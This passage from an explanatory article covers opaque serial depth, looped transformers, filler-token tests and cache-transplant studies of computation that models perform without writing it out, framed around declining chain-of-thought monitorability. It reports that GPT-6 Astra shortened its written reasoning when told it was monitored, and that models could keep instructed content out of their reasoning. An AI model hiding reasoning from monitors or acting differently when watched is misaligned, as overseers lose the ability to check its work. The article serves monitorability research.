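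Next, the researcher marks certain points in the computation as interpretable, usually the tokens. For each marked point $u$, the researcher takes the function $f_\theta^u$ that computes it from the marked points before it. Opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths:

$$\max_{u}\; \mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta^{u})$$

Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on depth from the operations the model actually performs. Their worked example is a network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units each. The first hidden layer has depth 2, for a multiplication and an activation function. The second has depth 4, because each unit also adds four numbers in pairs, which takes two rounds. The output has depth 3, which brings the total to 9.

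For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives upper bounds of 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, both at maximum context length. The bound grows only slightly with text length, because each attention head has to add up values from more positions. For the larger model it is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20. This matches the toy example, where further positions added no lookups.

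Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates the bound automatically. For Gemma 3, its results are about 28 per cent higher than those they calculated by hand. For a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, they got a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth. However, the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers and they measured it at only 512 tokens, so its design may not explain the whole difference.

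The absolute numbers depend heavily on what counts as one step. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* allows each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and gets 1,954 for the smallest Gemma 3 model instead of 4,490. A depth is therefore only meaningful next to another one that someone calculated in the same way. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a residual stream of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, Redwood gives an approximate formula:

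$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

A model with 100 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 numbers and a context of about a million tokens would have a depth of 8,900. With a context of about a thousand tokens, the depth would still be 7,900.

Redwood found no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000. It estimates from past trends that the depth of ordinary transformers grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years. Other designs could increase depth much faster because they replace sampled tokens with unreadable states.

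| Design | Longest computation between readable points |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Layers that pass a state directly from one position to the next | $O((L + T)\log D)$ |
| Last layer's vector fed back in place of each reasoning token | $O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ |
| Unreadable memory kept between queries | no limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

These results come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $D$ the size of the internal vectors and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps. The expressions give rates of growth, without constant factors. They are upper bounds, so they can make a design look deeper than it is. Mamba, for example, normally passes a state from each position to the next. Redwood points out that software can compute the same results in parallel with only a logarithmic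 increase in depth, so Mamba's real depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

Long chains of trivial operations also distort the depth measure. Much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high depth comes from a routine that repeatedly rescales a group of 16 numbers. The routine runs twice in each of 61 layers and adds about 100 steps each time, or about 12,200 in total. Redwood considers this a flaw in the measure because a routine that has no learned parameters and handles only 16 numbers can't do any dangerous reasoning.

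The measure also does not test whether tokens marked as interpretable are actually readable. Redwood counts a token as interpretable if its meaning comes from pre-training on material that people can understand, even if later training makes the model's reasoning illegible. A model can therefore have a low opaque serial depth and still write a chain of thought that nobody can follow. Redwood chose this rule so that companies can work out the depth of a planned model before they train it.

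### Running the same layers again

*Recurrent depth*, or looping, gives a model more steps per token without adding layers. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), in 华尔街见闻's Chinese translation *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model with 22 layers. After a vector passes through all 22 layers, the model sends it through them again before producing a token. Both passes use the same weights, which saves memory, but they require about as much arithmetic as a model with 44 separate layers. The developers found that a third pass improved the model too little to justify the extra computation.

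A looped model sends the vector back through the first layer's weights. This is consistent with the premise that only the sampled token returns to the first layer, because the vector stays at the same position and makes a fixed number of passes. In the toy model, two passes through the four layers allow eight lookups at every position instead of four, and a row of dots still adds none, as would be true of an ordinary model with eight layers. Redwood Research therefore multiplies a model's depth by the number of passes.

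A looped model can vary the number of passes it makes per token. Huginn, an experimental looped model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025, can run up to 64. Whoever runs such a model can change its depth with a setting, whereas a conventional model's depth is fixed in training.

This comparison with an ordinary deeper model also assumes that each pass has its own cache entries. Nanbeige's passes do, but some looped models save memory by sharing entries between passes. Baert (2026) points out in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* that sharing can remove the limit. Suppose the toy model's second pass overwrites the cache entries from its first. Position 1 completes eight lookups as before. When position 2 begins its first pass, the entry it reads in layer 1 comes from the second pass at position 1 and already contains the result of the fourth lookup.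 Position 2 can therefore start with the fifth lookup and reach the twelfth by the end of its second pass, and position 3 can reach the sixteenth.

Each new position now adds four lookups, even if the model writes only dots. The tokens are still needed to provide the positions, but the results no longer have to pass through them. Huginn has a mode like this, in which later passes overwrite a limited number of cache slots. Baert quotes an observation by Huginn's developers that sharing makes the computation deeper than one would expect from the number of passes.

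It is less clear whether this works well in practice. Nanbeige's developers halved the cache's size by sharing one cache between both passes, but the model performed worse, and they released the version with separate entries.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Fortune wrote in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) that part of the model's reasoning was therefore no longer in natural language. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping for the sake of the model's visible reasoning.

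*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki's public statement that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". In the statement, he doesn't say how many passes Astra makes, or whether it makes more than one. GPT-4's depth isn't public either, so outsiders can't calculate Astra's depth from the ratio. Redwood suspects that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors and still fit Pachocki's description.

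If Pachocki meant the depth of the whole computation between readable tokens, looping hasn't made Astra very different from a conventional model with more layers. Baert objects that Pachocki didn't say whether the figure covers a single token or a whole answer, and that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how Astra stores its cache. The difference is negligible if each pass has its own cache entries, but if passes share them, a model with low depth per token could still do very long computations without writing a token. There is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache between passes.

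*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worries more about what the design would make possible later. OpenAI might have set the number of passes low for now, in a model that could run many more with little or no further training. He asked whether the model would perform better with more passes, and whether future models with a similar design could easily go much deeper. According to the post, this depends on whether running many passes is worthwhile, which is still uncertain. By contrast, a developer who wants a deeper conventional model has to spend compute on the extra layers throughout training.

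Researchers also disagree about how much depth is safe. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, once proposed that an AI counts as relying primarily on text if it never does more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through words. By his count, one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so 250 passes would stay within the limit. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks a limit of this kind is falsely reassuring. The circuit complexity experts he consulted told him that a bound on depth is of little use unless it is very low. The shuffles show why, since ten rounds of pairing replace more than a thousand steps.

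The press reports also connected looping with reasoning that readers can't see. In a separate note, *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, Raschka replies that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress a chain of thought, but adds hidden computation before each token, as ordinary layers do. A model with more passes through its layers might need fewer written steps, but so might a larger model. According to 华尔街见闻's summary, his preferred explanation for fewer written steps is that more capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. In OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 family, the smaller model Luna needed 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and nobody concluded from this that Sol was harder to interpret.

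This is a good reason not to treat a short chain of thought as evidence of looping, but it doesn't show that Astra is as easy to monitor as its predecessors. Redwood, citing OpenAI's system card for Astra, reports that the model's chain of thought is substantially less monitorable. Redwood says the cause is unclear but thinks greater depth may have contributed significantly. Pachocki called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse, for reasons unrelated to architecture changes. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes his later, blunter remark that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

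Baert also ran an informal test of long calculations with the chain of thought switched off. Astra handled calculations roughly three to four times as long as the next-best OpenAI model could. He acknowledges that this doesn't prove anything about Astra's architecture. The model may simply have learned to use its layers better, for example by combining operations in pairs or by guessing final values from statistical patterns, which Baert found it doing on some of his tasks.

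## Reasoning without visible steps, and what filler tokens add

Baert's calculations are an example of a *no-CoT* test, in which a model has to answer without writing any reasoning. Researchers often repeat such a test with *filler tokens* between the question and the answer. These tokens carry no information about the task, and can be a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, for example. In 2023, nearly all the large models tested did no better with filler than without it. Several newer models do better with filler, and models can now solve much harder problems without writing anything before the answer.

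### The two measurements

Let $A_0$ be the share of questions that a model gets right when it answers at once, and $A_n$ the share it gets right when $n$ filler tokens come first. The gain from filler is

$$G(n) = A_n - A_0$$

Chat models tend to write explanations, so getting an immediate answer takes some care. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher can compare the probabilities the model gives each answer letter as its next token. When the answer is a number, the researcher can switch off the model's reasoning and begin its reply with a word such as "Answer:", so that the next token has to start the answer. Long answers weaken the test because each token the model writes goes back into the first layer. If it writes a ten-digit number one digit at a time, the early digits can help with the later ones.

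Filler dots give the model more positions at which to work on the question, although they add no layers and contain no information about the question. If that extra work makes the model answer correctly more often after fifty dots, the results of the work reached the answer through the cache.

A gain from filler tokens can also have causes other than extra computation. Unfamiliar text may change how a model responds to any question, for instance by disrupting a tendency to give careless answers or to use a format that the scoring software rejects. One control is to put the dots before the question. A position can't use information from later ones, so the model can't work on the question at those dots, but they make the prompt just as unusual. If they help as much as dots after the question, the gain doesn't come from extra computation on the question.

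Some researchers repeat the question instead of adding dots, which can also help by letting the model process the question again with all of it in context. If a question lists twenty names and then asks how many belong to composers, the model processes every name before it reaches the instruction. In the repeated copy, it can process each name with the instruction already in context. The repeated question contains no intermediate results, so the model still does any extra computation without writing it out. But the repeated question has content that dots lack, so a gain from it doesn't show that the model could have made use of dots.

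Solved examples in the prompt, known as *few-shot* examples, can mislead in a similar way. They show the model what kind of answer to give, so the prompts with and without filler need the same examples. It is also safer for the researcher to supply the filler, because a model that counts to 20 by itself could in principle skip a number and use the gap as a signal.

An apparent gain from filler may also be due to chance, especially if a researcher tries many lengths of filler and reports the best. If a model goes from 45 to 51 correct answers on a hundred questions, it may have gained six answers and lost none, or gained twenty and lost fourteen. A paired test, such as McNemar's, counts only the questions whose outcome changed. If filler made no difference, a split at least as uneven as six to none would occur about 3 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as twenty to fourteen about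 39 per cent.

### The first tests on large models

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used filler tokens to test whether a chain of thought helps because of its words or just because it gives the model more positions before it answers. In the second case, the model could be doing useful work that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

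"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers collected 100 chains of thought for each question, then replaced the reasoning with filler tokens, each made of a space and three dots. They varied the number of filler tokens in steps of five, from zero to the length of the longest chain of thought for that question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the eight sets and fell slightly on two, possibly because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

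How much this result proves depends on how much room there was for improvement. The same model's scores with and without a real chain of thought give an idea:

| Question set | Accuracy without CoT (%) | Accuracy with CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 |
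| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96 | 96 |

Only the algebra problems improved by more than five points when the model wrote out its reasoning. Even a full chain of thought did little on the other sets, so there was little reason to expect filler dots to do more. That makes the algebra result the informative one, and on those problems the model clearly needed the written reasoning.

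Redwood Research tested more models in the same year and found one exception. The models had to write filler, such as the alphabet or the numbers up to 20, before answering. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with the filler and often made mistakes writing it. The GPT-3 family also did no better on a varied set of reasoning tasks, even by the more sensitive measure of the probability each model gave the correct answer.

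GPT-4 was tested with and without filler on four kinds of mathematical problem. Filler made no difference on continuing quadratic sequences, and the results for addition and greatest common divisors were too noisy to interpret. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with filler, a difference far too large to be chance. A slightly different prompt gave a similar gain.

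The gain on GSM8K was puzzling because word problems mostly consist of steps that depend on one another, and filler doesn't add layers for computing them. By contrast, a model looking for a greatest common divisor could use extra positions to test many candidates in parallel. One suggested explanation for the gain was that the odd text pushed GPT-4 out of habits from chat training, which may have made its mathematics worse. Another was that the filler changed which parts of the network processed the question, assuming, as was common then, that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model. Neither explanation involves any computation at the filler positions, and the experiment couldn't rule them out.

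### Training models to use filler

A model may not have learned to use filler if it has never needed it. Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Think before you speak* by training models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters with a special *pause token*. During pre-training, they inserted the token at a random tenth of the positions in each text and didn't train the models to predict it. They then fine-tuned the models on each task with 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer. They also trained versions with pauses at only one of the two stages, or at neither.

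The larger model, when trained with pauses at both stages, did better than an ordinary one on eight of nine tasks. Its score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, and by 8 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. On GSM8K it rose only from 7.5 to 8.5 per cent. The smaller model gained on six tasks. This surprised Goyal and colleagues, who had thought that smaller models might need the extra capacity more. They suggest that a small model may not have enough parameters to do many different computations at the new positions.

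Models trained with pauses only in the later stage had smaller gains on about five tasks and got worse at GSM8K. Adding 10 or 50 dots to an ordinary model's input gave no gain, as in Lanham and colleagues' test. Goyal and colleagues suspect that ordinary pre-training teaches a model to compute its answers quickly, which keeps it from making full use of the delay.

In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, pauses after the question generally worked better than pauses before it, which a pure format effect wouldn't explain. A model pre-trained with pauses but tested without them was clearly better on only two tasks, so most of the benefit came from having the pauses when it answered. However, the researchers reported the better of two pause lengths for each task, which slightly inflates the results. On GSM8K, the gain with 10 pauses disappeared with 50. Most of the improvement was in finding and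 recalling information, and the one-point gain on word problems is weak evidence that the models learned to take several steps without writing them down.

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) wanted tasks on which filler tokens had to make a difference. One was a version of the problem of finding three numbers that sum to zero. Each input is a short string of digits, and the model must say whether any three inputs sum to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. For the inputs 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the last three sum to 10 in both positions, which counts as zero without the carry.

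A model can solve this by adding every pair of inputs and looking for a third input that completes each sum. Four inputs make six pairs, starting with 05 + 75 = 70. The pairs are independent, so a separate dot can handle each one. The dot adds its pair in one layer and searches for the third input in the next. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found one.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer, 34-million-parameter transformer from scratch. Half of the training examples listed the pair sums, and the other half had dots instead. On problems with twelve inputs of three digits each, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy with dots. A model that had to answer immediately was right 66 per cent of the time, close to guessing, even though it trained for 25 passes through the data instead of five. With six inputs, both models could learn the task.

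To check whether the model did useful computation at the dots, the researchers froze all of the trained model except its last attention layer, then retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. The model took fourteen inputs, which make 91 pairs, and normally had 184 dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98 per cent when the layer had 60 per cent of them. That fits a method that adds pairs of inputs, since about half the dots are enough to cover every pair once. On a simpler version of the problem that a model can solve without filler, 2 per cent of the dots were enough for a perfect score. The retrained layer therefore wasn't solving the problem from scratch.

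The second task shows a benefit from reading the inputs again. The model has to count the pairs of inputs that sum to zero, but every input has been shifted by a hidden amount, and the key to the shifts comes only at the end. As filler, the model gets the shifted inputs a second time with dots in between. The best of five training runs reached 93.6 per cent accuracy with this filler and 78.7 per cent without it, compared with 95.1 per cent when the model wrote out the unshifted inputs. The model can't work out the unshifted inputs until the key appears, so it needs later positions in which to do so.

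The model learned to use the dots only when trained on the right examples. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, its accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent in all three attempts, no better than without filler. They also trained it on examples of written reasoning closer to the way people work, which checks a triplet's second digits only if the first digits sum to zero, so each step depends on the result of the last. In eight of nine attempts, what the model learned from these examples didn't carry over to the dots. In the ninth, the model did well, but it was nearly as accurate with a tenth of the dots, so it had probably found another way to solve the problem.

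These very small models worked on artificial tasks and received their inputs as specially prepared vectors instead of ordinary text. The experiment does show that a standard transformer can do hidden computation at dots, and that the architecture doesn't explain why earlier models failed to benefit. Pfau and colleagues thought the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit, but expected this to change if ordinary language contained enough problems that divide into independent parts and enough text showing how to divide them.

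### Newer models gain without special training

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported that some large models do benefit from filler tokens. He gave them competition mathematics problems, made them answer without a chain of thought, and put filler such as counting numbers before the answer. He had not trained any of them to use filler. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45 to 51 per cent. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, a few months after the negative results on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5.

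For Opus 4.5, repeating the problem worked about as well as counting. Since counting doesn't repeat any of the problem, a second reading is probably not the whole explanation. For weaker models, repetition was more reliable than counting. Those models may benefit mainly from the second reading, or a long row of numbers may interfere with their reasoning.

The six-point gain is modest, and Opus 4.5 must still have failed more than 80 per cent of the problems it had failed before. Greenblatt found a larger effect in a further study, which included three-*hop* questions, where the model has to recall three facts and each depends on the one before. An example is "What is the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the Union is the atomic number of carbon?" Carbon is element 6, the sixth state was Massachusetts, and its flower is the mayflower. With 300 counting tokens,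 the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on three-hop questions rose from 18 to 34 per cent.

Filler can make each step more reliable without adding steps, which may explain how it nearly doubles the score on a task whose steps must happen in order. If, as a simplification, each of the three lookups succeeds independently with the same probability $p$, the model gets all three right with probability $p^3$. A score of 18 per cent then corresponds to $p \approx 0.56$, and 34 per cent to $p \approx 0.70$. An improvement of that size is plausible if several positions try the same lookup in parallel and later layers combine their results. Filler may also reduce the number of layers each lookup needs.

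These results are behavioural, so they can't completely exclude an effect of the prompt's format. A general effect is less likely because older models didn't benefit from dots and counting, which are just as unusual in their prompts, but the format could still affect newer models differently. Transplants can settle the question when a model's weights are public, as Brauer and colleagues did for DeepSeek V3.

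### How hard a problem can be

The gain from filler measures only what the extra positions add. To find out how much models can do without writing in total, Greenblatt estimated a *time horizon*, the time a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, developed this kind of measure for longer tasks. The method fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

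$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the problem, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as problems get longer. The probability of success is one half when $t = h$. Greenblatt got a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 without a chain of thought, and estimated that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. If repeating the problem improved a model's score, he used the improved score, so these horizons include some of the benefit of extra positions.

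A language model estimated how long each problem would take a human competitor, which Greenblatt gave as an important caveat. If the model's estimates are all too low by the same factor, the horizon is too low by that factor, but the doubling time is still right. If the model underestimates the times for hard problems more than for easy ones, the true growth is faster than the fitted curve. If it overestimates the times for hard problems more, the true growth is slower.

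In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a much higher figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra solved problems, without written working, that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The highest figure for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

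Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Astra in September 2026. If the horizon had kept doubling every nine months from 3.5 minutes, it would have been about 7 minutes in September 2026 and wouldn't have reached 40 minutes until the middle of 2028. The two series may not be comparable, because AISI may have chosen different problems, a different standard of human competitor or a different success rate. The jump within AISI's own results is harder to dismiss because it is nearly sevenfold. Baert's informal test of long calculations also showed a change in the same direction.

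However, Astra doesn't necessarily take as many steps as a person would in 40 minutes. A competitor may spend half an hour looking for the right idea and two minutes using it, while a model that recognises the type of problem can go straight to the idea. A model may also remember part of a solution from training, since many competition problems and their answers are public. The figure measures which problems the model can solve, but is little guide to how many dependent steps it takes to solve them.

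AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning as part of a wider trend, alongside other evidence from pre-release tests. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

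In another AISI test, which concerns long chains of thought more directly, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, 凤凰网科技 reports, but had trouble keeping it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. A model that can solve a short problem silently may therefore still be unable to keep a subject out of a long chain of thought. Because the models had explicit instructions, the test doesn't show how often they leave things out without being told to.

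### Why the scores have risen

OpenAI published a study of the trend on 10 November 2026, comparing its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that OpenAI's researchers found newer models increasingly able to solve hard tasks without writing detailed intermediate steps. The researchers attribute the loss of transparency to greater capability, but also to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power.

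Better pre-training can raise a no-CoT score by giving the base model (the network before any further training) more reliable recall and methods that use fewer layers per step. A change of architecture can also raise the score by adding depth, as looping does. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change at OpenAI that seems to make models more capable by letting them compute for longer before each token.

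Outsiders can't tell how much of Astra's score comes from such a change. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), Pachocki called The Information's report "confused" but didn't deny that the model uses greater depth. A fair comparison would need two models with the same pre-training but different depths, or one model that can run with more or fewer passes through its layers.

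OpenAI found, in earlier research described by Инк, that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for the same result. A company that handles millions of requests therefore has a reason to prefer the model that writes less, since it can save money and time.

A model that doesn't need all of its written steps may also drop some for other reasons. According to Astra's system card, as quoted by Infobae, the model shortened its chain of thought in one evaluation when OpenAI merely told it that someone was monitoring the text. If a problem had required every written step, shortening the text should have reduced accuracy. The quoted result doesn't include accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the model performed the missing steps in its internal states or never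 needed them.

### One position or many

No-CoT tests reflect computation throughout the prompt, so the common description of them as measuring what a model can do in a single forward pass is misleading if it suggests that all the work happens at the answer position. A competition problem may be a hundred tokens long, and the model computes a full set of states at every token. It can already retrieve facts at those positions, as in the tungsten question. The immediate-answer score $A_0$ includes all such work, as do AISI's figure of 40 minutes and Greenblatt's of 3.5 minutes. Greenblatt's figure may also include work at repeated copies of the problem.

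The gain from filler doesn't show how much a model relies on the cache either. A model that gains nothing may be doing all its work at the answer position, or it may rely heavily on the cache and already have enough positions in the question. The small transformer that needed only 2 per cent of its dots for the easier problems would have gained almost nothing from the rest. A model may also lack layers rather than positions, in which case no amount of filler will help.

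These tests also don't put an upper limit on hidden work in a long answer. Greenblatt's multi-hop questions came with 300 extra positions, while a reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. Each of those tokens gives the model another position at which to compute something that doesn't appear in the text. But unlike with dots, the model also has to work out what to write next at each position, and the words it has already written may draw its attention elsewhere. A model that gains from counting to 300 might gain more from a long text, or less. We can't tell which from accuracy alone, because in an ordinary chain of thought the words and the model's internal states change together.

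## What the cached states at filler positions contain

Filler tokens let researchers separate the two, because the dots stay the same while the internal states change with the question. Brauer and colleagues used this to test the bypass in two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. They measured how much filler improved the models' answers, looked for intermediate results in the states at the filler positions, and copied those states from one question to another.

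### Four tasks and the gain from filler

Each of the four tasks has an intermediate result that the researchers know but the model never writes down. Three require the model to recall facts. The fourth is a system of equations whose variables have nonsense names and random values, so the model has to compute the intermediate result from numbers in the prompt.

| Task | Example | Unwritten result | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler (%) | Kimi K2, without → with filler (%) |
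|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 35 | 54 → 72 | not reported |
| Two-fact addition | atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Letter position | last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | Chandigarh | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? | 79 | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

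The higher figure in each pair comes from a filler length that worked well, so it slightly overstates the gains, but every length gave a significant improvement on the equations. Kimi K2 was tested on easier equations than DeepSeek V3, so the two models' equation scores aren't comparable.

DeepSeek V3 gained three points on two-fact addition with counting as filler, but more answers changed than this net gain shows. Of the 1,500 questions, 135 went from wrong to right, and the reported p-value of about 0.0005 implies that a little over 80 went from right to wrong. Filler evidently disrupts some calculations while it helps others.

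Filler placed before the question didn't help, so the gain doesn't come from the unusual format. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well on one-fact addition, while scrambled numbers or letters gave accuracy about ten points lower. A scrambled sequence is harder to predict, which may interfere with the calculation.

Not every large model benefits on every task. Alibaba's Qwen 3 480B improved from 43 to 47 per cent on letter positions but didn't improve on addition. DeepSeek V3 had no significant gain, going from 16.7 to 18.0 per cent, on the generated arithmetic in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). One reason for the difference may be that those expressions contain five to seven operations, while the equations need only four.

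A model can also produce the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues tested this on Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2 that Moonshot trained to reason in text. They showed it examples of filler followed by an answer and told it not to reason in words. On the equations, it was right 28.7 per cent of the time without filler, 39.2 per cent after writing 25 dots and 45.8 per cent after counting to 25. These figures cover only the 71 per cent of attempts in which it followed the format. In another 21 per cent, it skipped the dots and answered at once. If it did this mostly on one kind of question, the comparison is slightly unfair.

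### How the answer position uses the dots

Without filler, the position where DeepSeek V3 forms its answer directs at most 15.8 per cent of its attention to the question, in layer 40. With filler, the question's share in that layer falls to 3 or 4 per cent, while the filler receives 13 per cent if there are ten dots and 18 per cent if there are a hundred. The filler positions direct 5 to 12 per cent of their own attention to the question in the middle layers, and late dots direct about a fifth of theirs to earlier dots. With or without filler, most of the answer position's attention goes to the instructions and solved examples.

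An indirect route from question to dots to answer thus largely replaces the direct one. But attention weights only show which positions a head reads, not what information it gets from them. A long row of dots next to the answer might draw attention without contributing anything.

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every position and noted which number scored highest. For two-fact addition with ten dots, they looked at the questions DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. The first atomic number was easiest to read at the label "Filler:", between the question and the dots, where it was the top number in 78.7 per cent of cases in layer 50. The second was easiest to read at one of the dots, where it was the top number in 57.8 per cent of cases in layer 51. The sum was clearest at the answer position, where it was the top number in 88.5 per cent of cases in layer 59. For tungsten and carbon,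 the two atomic numbers are 74 and 6, and the sum is 80.

Both addends are clearest at nearly the same depth, so the model may well retrieve them in parallel. The order along the row therefore does not establish an order in time. Without filler, the sum is still readable at the answer position, but the addends are faint and not clearly separated.

When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, the addends were often still readable at the filler positions, but the sum rarely was. The researchers pooled the readings from all filler positions and found both addends among the top two numbers in 55 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 34 per cent of correct ones. The sum was in the top two in 2 per cent of wrong answers and 22 per cent of correct ones. The addends probably rank higher in wrong answers because the sum rarely takes one of the top two places.

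A missing sum is partly to be expected when the answer is wrong, because the last layers already resemble the output. The presence of the addends is more informative, because it suggests that the model recalled both facts but failed to add them. On questions about capitals, by contrast, DeepSeek V3's states contained a readable city name in 58 per cent of correct answers but only 48 per cent of wrong ones, so the model probably made some of those errors in recalling the city.

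All of these readings come from copies of the models with most weights rounded to four bits to save memory. The researchers repeated the two-fact analysis on DeepSeek V3 at its original 8-bit precision. The first addend and the sum were clearest at the same positions as before, and the second addend's peak moved by four positions. A different lens, which estimates how a change to a state would affect later layers, gave the same positions and layers for all three numbers.

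### Copying the dots from one question to another

Brauer and colleagues used KV-cache transplants to test whether the answer depends on these numbers. For one-fact addition, they formed 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts. One pair might be Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 107. With the Mozart question as the donor, they would copy its states at 100 dots into the silicon run and record the rank of 128 among all possible next tokens before and after the transplant.

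Across the pairs, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11. It became the model's answer (a full swap) in 13 per cent of all pairs, and in 22 per cent of pairs where the donor run had been right and the receiving run wrong. The effect grew with the number of dots.

In 409 equation pairs, the final questions had the same arithmetic but different values for the variable. The donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, and 6.4 per cent of pairs had a full swap. Because the donor's answer became more likely, the states at the dots must carry information specific to the donor's question, and the model must use it.

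The researchers also used two-fact addition to test whether the location of each number mattered. They chose questions that shared one element and differed in the other, and used 50 dots, which gave 53 filler positions including the label. For each addend, they selected the positions where, in at least one layer, it was the top number in more than 15 per cent of correct answers. They then copied all the filler states, only those at the selected positions, or only those at the remaining positions.

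| Element that differs | States copied | Places the donor's answer rose | Full swaps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | all 53 positions | 70 | 7.4 |
| First | 12 positions where its number is readable | 65 | 4.4 |
| First | the other 41 | 12 | 0.0 |
| Second | all 53 positions | 58 | 2.8 |
| Second | 16 positions where its number is readable | 49 | 1.1 |
| Second | the other 37 | 12 | 0.2 |

For the first element, twelve positions produced 93 per cent of the effect of all 53, while more than three times as many other positions had very little effect. This is good evidence that the logit lens had found states the answer depends on. It doesn't prove that the answer depends on the number itself, because the same positions may also hold the element's name, from which later layers could retrieve the number again. The equations have no such names, and although their starting value could still act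 as a label, it was hard to read at the dots, while the computed value was easy to read.

Most transplants disturbed the answer without replacing it with the donor's. For the equations, copying the states changed the answer in about 35 per cent of pairs, but the new answer usually wasn't the donor's. One likely reason is that the answer position can still read the question directly, and mixing conflicting values may produce a third number. The answer position also seems to do the last part of the calculation itself, since the sum is clearest there. In one-fact addition, some donor runs gave wrong answers, so their states may not have contained the right number.

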